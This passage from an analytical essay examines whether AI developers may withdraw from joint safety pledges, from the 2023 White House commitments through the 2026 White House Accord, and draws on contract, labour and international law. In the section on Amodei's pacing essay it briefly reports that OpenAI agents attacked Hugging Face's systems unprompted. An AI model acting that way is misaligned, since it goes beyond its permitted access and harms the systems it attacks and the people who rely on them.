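# Whether and when AI developers may withdraw from voluntary joint safety commitments

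## The joint commitments and what they say about leaving

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed a series of shared safety pledges. Governments arranged most of them. The companies promised precautions such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders check their work, but in most cases no court or regulator would enforce these promises. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. A joint safety commitment is a safety pledge that several developers make together, either in one text or in response to one another. These commitments set out much of what a company will do but include very little about how, when or why it may stop.

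The latest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company should, among other things, have an outside auditor check its safety controls. Suppose that by the spring of 2027 one of the six no longer wants the auditor, perhaps because the audits are slowing its releases or a competitor abroad is catching up. The Accord has no clause on whether the company may simply stop, whom it would have to tell and how long beforehand, or whether it would still be a signatory if it dropped the auditor and kept everything else. The older pledges are not much better on these points.

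### Withdrawal, breach, revision and lapse

People often say a company is "walking away" from a joint commitment when they mean any of four different things: withdrawal, breach, revision or lapse. A company withdraws by announcing that from some date it is no longer a party, though it still owes whatever it owed for the period before that date. Breach means failing to do what the commitment requires while still a party. A company that dismisses its auditor in March, keeps its name on the Accord and tells nobody has committed a breach, even if its managers privately think they have left. Revision changes the terms but not the parties. For example, the six companies might agree at one of their meetings that an audit every second year is enough. A commitment lapses when it ends on a date or event set in advance, without anyone having to decide at the time.

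Breaches are easily confused with withdrawals and policy updates. To someone outside the company, a quiet withdrawal looks the same as a breach, since the auditor has gone in both cases. A company accused of breach also has an obvious motive to describe what it did as a withdrawal or a policy update.

The difference between withdrawal, revision and lapse has consequences. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so it cannot repair a failure that has already happened. Revision needs the consent of whoever holds the power to revise. Where a text gives that power to each company separately, a company can remove everything a promise requires without ever leaving it. A company that stops complying because it says a commitment has lapsed needs no excuse if the event that ends the commitment has occurred, but is otherwise in breach.

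How a company's withdrawal affects the other signatories depends on the kind of promise. Some promises are strictly joint, meaning that the companies commit to something they can only do together, such as meeting to write common standards. Many more are parallel, meaning that each company promises the same thing for itself and could keep doing it without the other signatories. A unilateral commitment is a pledge that one company makes alone, whatever others do.

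A single agreement can contain both joint and parallel promises, as the Accord does. Under the Accord, each company should have its own controls, auditor and board committee, while the regular meetings require the other signatories. If one signatory dropped its auditor, the remaining five could still meet their own auditing commitments, though they might lose some of their reasons for doing so.

### The White House commitments of 2023

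Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of the pledges on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden received their executives at the White House. Eight more companies followed that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of these are not usually considered frontier developers, which suggests that the White House wanted a broad range of companies as much as it wanted the leading laboratories.

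The companies made eight promises. They would test models before release, with experts inside and outside the company trying to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters of a trained model). They would let outsiders look for and report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish accounts of what their models can and cannot do. They would also research the risks of AI to society and work on systems that help with large public problems such as disease and climate change. The promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market.

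Unlike the Accord, the 2023 text has a term on duration. The companies said they intend the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. This lapse clause is reasonable, since the pledge was meant to serve until legislation arrived, but it is loose in at least three respects.

The companies did not specify whose regulations count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers more but applies to the European market. A signatory that wanted to be free of the commitments could cite either law. The natural reply is that neither law covers the whole list, and that companies making an American pledge had federal rules in mind. The wording somewhat supports this reply,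 since "substantially the same issues" most easily means the issues taken together. But it does not rule out each promise lapsing separately once a law covers it.

The companies also did not provide for a regulation that is issued and then revoked. MIT Technology Review's *How's AI self-regulation going?* (2024) reports that the White House later issued an executive order that expanded on the commitments and required developers to share certain safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The duration sentence does not settle whether the order counted as a regulation on the same issues. If it did, some of the commitments lapsed in 2023, and it is unclear whether they revived when the order was revoked. Otherwise, they have stayed in effect throughout.

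The loose wording that matters most for leaving is the verb in the statement that the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations arrive. A promise to do something until a certain event is hard to square with a freedom to stop at will, because stating the duration would then be pointless. If the statement is read as such a promise, a company that stopped before the regulations arrived would owe an explanation. But people can honestly intend something and later change their minds. The statement therefore gives outsiders grounds to complain about an early exit without quite ruling one out.

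MIT Technology Review was blunter on the first anniversary, arguing that because the commitments are opt-in, companies can always opt out again, and can change their policies whenever it suits them without real consequences. This is a fair description of enforcement, but it doesn't address what the signatories had told the public to expect. The same article credits the pledge with some progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and considers such pledges useful for public pressure and for creating norms, which a company would be leaving if it withdrew.

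Individual companies may make commitments beyond those listed, but the text has no procedure for reducing their commitments, giving notice or withdrawing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the governments of Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a more detailed pledge that included companies from more countries. Sixteen companies had accepted it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. A few others joined later.

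The central duty was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under the Seoul text, each company assesses the risks of its models from before training through deployment. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it will keep risks within them, and says what it will do if a model reaches one. The strongest promise is that, in the extreme case, a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot apply safeguards that keep the risk below the thresholds.

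The 2023 text had nothing like that last promise, which is also the one a company would be most tempted to abandon. It constrains a company only when a model is finished or nearly so, after the money has been spent and when rivals may be about to release something similar. The Seoul text has no terms for withdrawing, though one would expect them in a text with such a promise. It also has no end date. The Paris summit was a deadline for publishing the framework, and the duties to assess risks and respect thresholds continue after it.

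The Seoul text does have a rule on revision. The signatories recognised that the science was changing and that their approaches to meeting the commitments might change with it. If they change an approach, they are to publish the change and explain it.

This rule covers a company's approach to the agreed outcomes, which implies that the company is still pursuing them. A company could use it to replace one test for biological risk with a better one, or to move a threshold that turned out to be in the wrong place. Abandoning thresholds altogether would be hard to justify under this rule, because that would be a withdrawal, and the text has no rule for withdrawals.

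Changing a threshold can have the same result as leaving the commitments. Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold at the point where a model gives real help to a person with basic laboratory training who wants to make a pathogen. A new model reaches that point and its safeguards fail. The company keeps its promise if it shelves the model and breaks it if it releases the model anyway. But it could also publish a new version of the framework, with a higher threshold and a paragraph of reasons, and release the model under that version. Formally, it would have revised its approach and would remain a signatory in good standing. Whether it has honored the commitment depends on whether its reasons are scientific, as the text provides, or only that the old threshold was inconvenient. The only protection here is the duty to give public reasons, which is modest but lets critics examine them.

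The rule also supports the argument that a company should publicly explain its withdrawal. If a company that merely adjusts its approach must explain what it changed and why, it would be strange if a company that abandons the whole commitment had to explain less. This conclusion is not in the Seoul text, and a company could reply that it agreed to explain only revisions. Even so, the argument is probably the best guide in the text to leaving decently.

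### The European Union's Code of Practice of 2025

Unlike the American and Seoul pledges, the European one is backed by a statute. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all providers of such models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, covers only providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

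A company joins the Code by sending a signed form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that signed the whole Code. Each company makes its commitments to the AI Office separately, so one company's departure would not change the others' commitments.

xAI and Meta, which both later signed the Accord, did not sign the full European Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

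Neither company withdrew from anything. Refusing to sign breaks no expectation that the company created, and Meta's reasons, whatever their merit, were available to everyone before anyone signed. A company that signed the Code and left a year later for the same reasons would have to explain what had changed. Unlike the other pledges, xAI's choice raises the question of whether a company that may join chapter by chapter may also leave that way, for instance by keeping safety and dropping copyright. It seems natural to infer that it may, but the inference is uncertain.

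The Act in effect puts a time limit on the Code. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. After that, the Code loses at least part of its function. The Act also directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as standards emerge, so the Code has an official reviser, which the 2023 and 2024 texts lack. Under the safety chapter, a signatory that updates its own framework must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office access to the new version. This is the same duty of explanation as in the Seoul commitments, except that the explanation goes to a regulator.

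Article 56 of the Act, which governs codes of practice, has no rule on withdrawal. It also does not settle whether signing one version of the Code counts as accepting the next. A signatory that wanted to leave would have to check the form it signed and the AI Office's guidance for any procedure. Its position would be clearer in one respect than under the other pledges, because the duties in the Act would apply whether it left or stayed.

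### The exchange of 12 September 2026

The next shared pledge, if it was one, had no common text. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not as halting training.

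Amodei's plan had three steps, each involving a different kind of commitment. In the first, every frontier developer would host a standing team of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. It called on governments to require the same of other companies, but did not make its own commitment depend on their doing so. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, and Amodei noted that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support. The third step requires an understanding between democratic and authoritarian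 governments.

Three other AI leaders responded to the essay on the day it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay was published at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted it with the words "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed the right way and that the details still needed work. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Altman had also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators.

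Berkowitz called this the day industry moguls vowed to limit themselves, but "vowed" is rather strong for most of what he quoted. Musk agreed with an essay, and Hassabis endorsed a direction while reserving the details. In the posts as quoted, neither man committed to doing anything by a certain time, and it is hard to withdraw from an opinion except by ceasing to hold it. Berkowitz added that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" and "oversight" meant.

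The pledge on embedded evaluators is firmer because it is clear what was promised. When OpenAI offered to match Anthropic's pledge, there were two parallel promises, the second made in response to the first. If Anthropic dismissed its evaluators, OpenAI could say it had nothing left to match, or it could keep its own promise without comment. The word "match" could mean either a conditional commitment, which binds only while a stated condition holds, or a plain promise to do the same thing.

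The essay also sets a limit on pacing. Berkowitz quoted Amodei's view that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise projects that had not slowed would overtake them. This comes close to naming in advance a reason for withdrawing. But it applies to the coordinated slowdown and not to the evaluators, whom a company could keep at any speed of development. A company that cited Chinese progress as its reason for dropping the evaluators would need another argument.

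### The White House Accord and its December milestones

Seventeen days after the exchange, the companies had a common text. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that Trump published it on social media the day it was signed, and explained that "super intelligence" in the title is his preferred name for AI. The document's other title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six people who signed with Trump were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI.

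Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD among those who attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul. Their example shows at least that a large AI company could stay outside the Accord and still attend the White House meeting, which is some evidence against the claim that leaving is unthinkable.

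The substance of the Accord is a set of four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted nearly in full. In summary, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that break into other systems;
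- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

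Only some of the text is worded as a promise. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, presents an analysis by a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States for security risks. The negotiator pointed out that the layers follow the words "we believe each company should implement", and that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show a statement worded that way to be false. "Will" appears only where the companies agree to meet. If that were the whole text, a company that left the four layers would only be changing its mind, and it could properly withdraw only from the meetings, which are the one strictly joint promise.

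Near the end of the text, the signatories also called the controls and audits critical to a safe future and added that "each of our companies are committed to doing this." That sentence is about the companies' own conduct, so a signatory that dropped its auditor could not easily claim that it had only expressed a belief about what companies in general ought to do. Whether the words show an intention to take on an obligation is a question for the law of promises, but when a signatory wants to leave, it is enough that a reader would expect the six signatories to do these things.

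The same sentence also affects how long the commitment lasts. It begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", just after the signatories allow that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into law. This could mean that the companies will have these controls even though no law now requires them, or that the commitment continues whether or not legislation arrives. On either reading, the Accord names no event that would end the commitment, as the 2023 text did. Legislation would have been the obvious candidate, but Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so even a clause copied from 2023 would have been unlikely to end the commitment soon.

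National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists many other gaps. The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, and it assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method. It does not require anyone to publish the audits, and it does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

The journal rightly listed these as weaknesses in the safeguards, but they also affect withdrawal. In September, a company that wanted to give notice had no obvious office to send it to, because there was no supervising agency. Without an audit standard, a company that found the Accord burdensome could choose a lighter audit and stay. Signatories have little reason to leave an undemanding commitment openly, which may be part of why nobody thought to include an exit clause specifying who may leave, for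 what reasons and how.

Some also expected the terms to grow. Duball quoted Zuckerberg telling reporters that the Accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The companies can revise the terms at their regular meetings, but the text has no voting rule, so it is unclear whether five signatories could adopt a standard over the sixth's objection, or whether the sixth would then have grounds to withdraw.

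The first addition came on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the signatories were to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted the news site Semafor, which described these as official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord".

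The milestones changed the position of a company that wants to stop. Before 3 December, it was hard to breach the Accord by delay because there was no deadline for hiring an auditor. After that date, there was one. The wording is firmer for some milestones than for others. The White House reported that the companies agreed to hire the auditor and committed to the minimum standards, but that they will only aim to meet the date for the board committee. A company whose committee first met in March 2027, after an honest effort to meet sooner, would have missed a target without breaking a promise. A company that still had no auditor that month could not use the same defense. However, this is the White House's wording of what the companies accepted, and a company in a dispute might prefer its own.

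The meeting settled two smaller matters in practice. The task force now looks like the natural body to notify if a company wants to leave, although no text gives it that role. The company that signed as xAI attended as SpaceX, so both sides evidently thought its signature still applied after a corporate reorganisation, and a company could not leave by changing its name.

The dates that CNA reported stop at the end of January 2027 and include neither a date for the first audit report nor an interval between audits. A company could therefore hire its auditor in December, convene its board committee in January and end the arrangement in February, having met every milestone. The documents do not specify whether that would be a breach, a withdrawal or just the completion of every dated commitment. It is more sensible to read it as a breach or a withdrawal, since internal controls and oversight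 that last eight weeks could hardly give the public the confidence that the signatories said they were working for.

A company that withdrew from the Accord would not be withdrawing from its earlier pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. Nvidia was in the second group of companies to sign the 2023 commitments, and xAI was among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. The 2023 commitments include outside testing before release, and under the Seoul commitments companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. A signatory that ended all external evaluation when it left the Accord could therefore inadvertently breach an earlier pledge. To avoid this, it would have to check what else it had promised and to whom.

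The table sets out the terms side by side.

| Commitment | Duration | Revision | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Voluntary Commitments (2023) | Companies intend them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues are in force | Companies may add commitments; no procedure for reducing them | No clause |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No end date; safety frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Companies may change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons | No clause |
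| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard appears | AI Office facilitates review of the Code; companies record changes to their own frameworks | No rule in Article 56 of the AI Act; the Act's duties continue for a company that leaves |
| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators and the replies (12 September 2026) | Anthropic's pledge took effect at once; no end date in the three-step list | No term in the three-step list or the quoted replies | No term in the three-step list or the quoted replies |
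| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | No end date; applies "regardless of whether this is required" | Regular meetings on standards, with no voting rule; possible later legislation | No clause |
| Accord milestones (3 December 2026) | Dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; none reported after that | None reported | None reported |

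## Whether signing shows an intention to be bound

A company's signature shows an intention to be bound if, judging from the words and context, the company meant to take on an obligation and not merely to state an aim. A signatory that undertook to use an auditor and then drops it has to justify doing so or admit to a breach, whereas one that merely called auditing a good idea can change its mind with little explanation.

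People and companies can intend to take on an obligation without intending it to be legally enforceable. Someone who promises to help a friend move house expects the friend to hold her to it, though neither of them imagines going to court. Whether the White House Accord creates an obligation is therefore a separate question from whether it has legal force, and the press has mostly dealt with legal force. The law of promises helps with both questions, because courts have often had to interpret documents as loose as this one.

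### The objective test and the Accord's wording

Courts in Britain and the United States ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have taken the signer's words and behaviour to mean in that setting, not what the signer privately intended. The classic English statement of this rule comes from Smith v Hughes (1871), in which a farmer and a racehorse trainer disagreed over whether the trainer had bought old oats or new. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing, he is bound as though he had meant to agree. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia landowner who had been drinking wrote out a sale of his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, and later claimed that he had been joking. The court made him sell because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously.

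Under this test, private views can neither release a company from a commitment nor create one. If a signatory's managers called the Accord political theatre in private emails, the emails would not release the company, because nobody outside the company could have known about them. An executive's sincere belief in auditing also would not commit the company if the text he signed was noncommittal.

Much of the Accord is noncommittal, because it introduces all four layers of controls and audits with the words "we believe each company should". The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, defines a promise as a show of intention to act in a specified way that justifies the other person in thinking a commitment has been made. An opinion about what every company should do doesn't meet this definition, just as a doctor who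 believes that every adult should exercise hasn't thereby promised to exercise.

Journalists who read the text disagreed about how much it demanded. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, kept the "should", while Republic World wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers. Business Standard reported that companies are "expected" to have internal controls, an oversight team and a board committee, but that they "have committed" to working with an outside auditor. The text gives no reason to treat the auditor differently, since it uses the same "should" for all four layers.

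The best evidence of an undertaking is the closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" refers to implementing the controls and audits, so the sentence applies the whole list of recommendations to the signatories themselves. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* likewise reported that the signatories "committed their companies to adopting the framework", and Mascellino read the statement the same way.

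A lawyer for a departing company would reply that "are committed" describes a state of mind and is not a promise, as when a company says it is committed to excellence. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation (1989). A bank had lent money to a tin-trading company whose parent wrote that it was "our policy" to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its debts. The tin market collapsed, the subsidiary failed, and the parent declined to pay. The trial judge thought the parent had broken a promise, but the appeal judges held that it had only stated its policy at the time of writing and had not promised to keep it. Similarly, a signatory could argue that it was committed to audits in September 2026 but no longer was by the spring.

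The comparison is imperfect, however, because there is no public record of the six companies refusing a firmer commitment and offering the closing sentence as a substitute. The Malaysian parent had refused to guarantee the loan, and the bank knew this and expected to charge a higher rate as a result, so it could hardly claim afterwards that the letter was a guarantee. The closing sentence also concerns the future, since the signatories had just allowed that the steps might one day become law. A reader would naturally conclude that the companies meant to have these controls in the future, not only that they favoured them when they signed.

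Two features outside the sentence support this reading. The Accord's other title is a "Joint Commitment", and Mascellino notes that it has a separate signature page. A signature page isn't conclusive, since people also sign open letters that don't oblige them to do anything. But people who sign open letters usually ask others to act, and the Accord's signers named their own companies as the ones that would act.

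Under the objective test, therefore, the companies fairly clearly took on an obligation. A reasonable reader would conclude that each of the six had undertaken to have the four layers in some form. How much each layer requires is less clear. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected in comments to the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). That is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that an audit was too shallow, but it matters much less when a company has no outside auditor at all, because that company has failed on any definition.

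### Honour clauses, "voluntary" and "morally binding"

Business parties can make a detailed agreement and still keep it out of court. The leading case is Rose and Frank v Crompton, which the House of Lords decided in 1924. An American firm had an arrangement to sell an English manufacturer's carbon-paper tissue. The parties wrote that the arrangement was not "a formal or legal agreement" and that no court in either country would have jurisdiction over it, but that they "honourably pledge themselves" to carry it out. The arrangement included a notice period, but when relations worsened, the English side ended the arrangement without giving notice, and the American firm sued.

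The firm lost on the arrangement as a whole because the judges gave effect to the honour clause. But it won on the individual orders that the English side had accepted before the break. Each accepted order was an ordinary contract, even though the framework was not. The same would probably hold under the Accord. Once a company hires an outside auditor, the engagement is a contract, with whatever fees and termination terms they agreed. A company might have no legal duty under the Accord and still owe its auditor money for ending the engagement early.

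The clause in Rose and Frank worked because it was explicit. Without such a clause, English courts presume that a commercial agreement is meant to be legally binding, and a party that denies this has a heavy burden of proof. In Edwards v Skyways (1964), an airline that was making pilots redundant agreed with their union to make them an "ex gratia" payment, then refused to pay. It argued that "ex gratia" showed it had never meant to be legally liable. The judge held that the phrase meant the airline admitted no earlier duty to pay, and that it had no bearing on whether the new promise was binding.

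The word "voluntary" has the same ambiguity. It can mean that nobody forced the companies to sign, or that they remain free to stop. Every ordinary contract is voluntary in the first sense, so that sense doesn't give a company a right to leave. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Republic World quote nearly all of the Accord, and the word does not appear in the passages they quote. It comes from people describing the Accord, who mostly use it to distinguish the Accord from legislation. Business Standard, for instance, called it "a voluntary commitment rather than legislation". That is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the companies are free to stop.

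President Trump's phrase "morally binding" is closer to an honour clause. Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), records a reporter asking him after the lunch whether the Accord was "binding in any way", and him answering, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." English football pools once printed almost the same idea on their coupons, which were "binding in honour only". In Jones v Vernon's Pools (1938), a man claimed that the company had lost his winning coupon, and the court rejected his claim because of that wording.

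The president's remark makes a poor honour clause, though, because he made it aloud, after the signing, and prefaced it with "I think". He was also just one of seven signatories, and the only one with no models to audit. CNA's *Trump, tech executives sign 'morally binding' AI document* reports that in the same session he called the Accord "almost like a Constitution" and "a form of protection", which taken literally would suggest much more than a moral obligation. Still, the executives of all six companies spoke to the same reporters that afternoon, so any who thought he had overstated the obligation could easily have disagreed.

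The absence of a written honour clause matters more in the United States than one might expect. Under the Restatement, parties who exchange promises with the usual elements of a contract do not need to intend legal consequences, unless they show an intention not to affect their legal relations. A company that wanted to rely on this exception would probably quote the president, but the phrase it quoted would also contain the word "binding". It would be difficult for the company to use part of the phrase to keep courts from intervening while rejecting the rest to claim that it owes nobody anything.

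### The same signature in British and American labour law

Collective labour agreements are the closest comparison to the Accord in ordinary law. An employer and a union sign a text, often in general language, that governs their conduct for years, and the public has an interest in their keeping to it. Britain and the United States have both had such agreements for over a century, but signing one has opposite legal consequences in the two countries.

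The leading British case arose in 1969, when the Ford Motor Company went to court to stop a strike. Ford argued that the unions had agreed to follow a disputes procedure before striking, and that the Amalgamated Union of Engineering and Foundry Workers and others had ignored it. Mr Justice Geoffrey Lane refused to treat the agreements as contracts. He considered their wording, which he thought consisted largely of "optimistic aspirations", and the practical difficulty of enforcing the agreements. He also considered a royal commission's report from the year before, which found that neither employers nor unions in Britain generally meant their agreements to be legally enforceable. He concluded that, without clear words to the contrary, such agreements were undertakings "binding in honour".

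Parliament then reversed the rule in the Industrial Relations Act 1971, under which a written collective agreement was presumed to be enforceable unless the parties wrote otherwise. Unions and employers responded by routinely adding a sentence that their agreement was not legally enforceable, and Parliament reversed the presumption again in 1974. Under section 179 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a collective agreement is now conclusively presumed not to be a legally enforceable contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be one. The parties may also choose to make only specified parts legally enforceable.

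In the United States, section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets employers and unions sue one another in federal court for violating their contracts. In Textile Workers Union v. Lincoln Mills (1957), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could develop a body of law for such suits and order a party to keep its agreement, in that case to arbitrate grievances. Although section 301 does not expressly state a presumption, it treats a signed labour agreement as a contract, and American employers and unions negotiate on that understanding.

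Neither rule covers the Accord, which is not a labour agreement, but the contrast between them shows that a signature alone is weak evidence of an intention to be bound, because readers interpret it in light of the surrounding law and practice. At one time, a union official in Detroit and one in Dagenham could have signed the same page, and only the American would have exposed his union to a lawsuit.

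The Accord's legal setting looks more like that of British collective agreements than American ones, even though the signatories are all American companies. Congress made American collective agreements enforceable through Section 301, but it has passed nothing similar for AI pledges. Most of the features that persuaded the judge in the Ford case are also present. The wording is general, a court would struggle to decide what counts as "robust" controls, and nobody has treated the 2023 or Seoul commitments as contracts. On the morning of the signing, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the president promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. After lunch he praised the companies for "self-policing". An executive who signed between those two remarks had little reason to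 think that signing created a right to sue.

The short history of joint AI safety commitments weakens the comparison. They are about three years old, whereas British employers and unions had kept the courts out of their agreements for generations, and many did so on principle. The practice of not suing over AI commitments may only show that nobody has yet had a good reason to.

The British rule is also narrower than it appears. When a collective agreement sets wages, those wages usually become part of each worker's employment contract, and the worker can sue for them. As with the orders in Rose and Frank, a text without legal force can create enforceable duties once someone writes its terms into another document. A developer that promised a customer in a sales contract to keep the Accord's controls would be bound by that promise, whatever happened to the Accord.

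### Public declarations by states

Contract law does not fit pledges to the world at large well, because a contract needs another party and usually something given in exchange. International law has a rule for public declarations that requires neither. The rule binds states, not companies, so it is only an analogy here, but it is the most developed legal answer to when a one-sided public statement creates an obligation and whether the speaker may withdraw it.

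Australia and New Zealand brought the Nuclear Tests cases against France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending in 1974, the French president and his ministers announced in a communiqué, at press conferences and at the United Nations that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. The International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France. A state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, and no other state has to accept the declaration or offer anything in return. The Court based this on good faith, since other states are entitled to rely on such a declaration. France's statements set no terms for withdrawal, but the Court refused to read into them an arbitrary power to reconsider.

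The same court was more cautious in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986. Mali's head of state had told a press agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision, even if the commission put the frontier through Mali's own capital. The judges found no binding commitment, because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement to accept the decision and had not. France, by contrast, had been addressing the whole world and had no obvious partner to sign an agreement with.

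In 2006, the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, collected the rule in ten Guiding Principles. To decide whether a declaration has legal effect, one considers its content, the circumstances in which the state made it, and how others reacted. The speaker must have authority to bind the state. The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt one reads them narrowly. Under the tenth principle, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Three factors help to determine whether a revocation is arbitrary:

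- any specific terms in the declaration about revocation;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

If companies were states, the Accord would easily pass the test of authority, because its signatories lead their companies. It would do less well on clarity, for the reason Weatherall gave. Reactions to it were also mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Many commentators saw the Accord as a gesture. The decision on Mali also counts against reading the Accord as binding. Six companies that could agree on a page of text could have agreed on a contract, and their choice of something looser suggests that they did not want to be bound.

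Anthropic's 12 September pledge on embedded evaluators fits the French pattern better than the Accord does, because it was public, unilateral and specific. By that analogy, it is the clearest undertaking of the autumn, even though it had no signature page and involved no president.

None of the AI pledges has a term on revocation, so the first factor does not help. The analogy is most useful to a departing company in showing what follows from that silence. On the reasoning in Nuclear Tests, a party that makes a serious public undertaking without reserving a right to withdraw it can withdraw it only for a reason that is not arbitrary. A company that ended its audits because they were tiresome would fail that standard. A changed-circumstances argument needs more care, because almost any company can find a circumstance that has changed.

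Precise wording still limits what others may demand. In 1995, France announced a new series of tests, this time underground, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. By the same logic, a signatory that kept its auditor but stopped publishing information about its models would not be breaking the Accord, which does not require publication.

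### Promises that others have relied on

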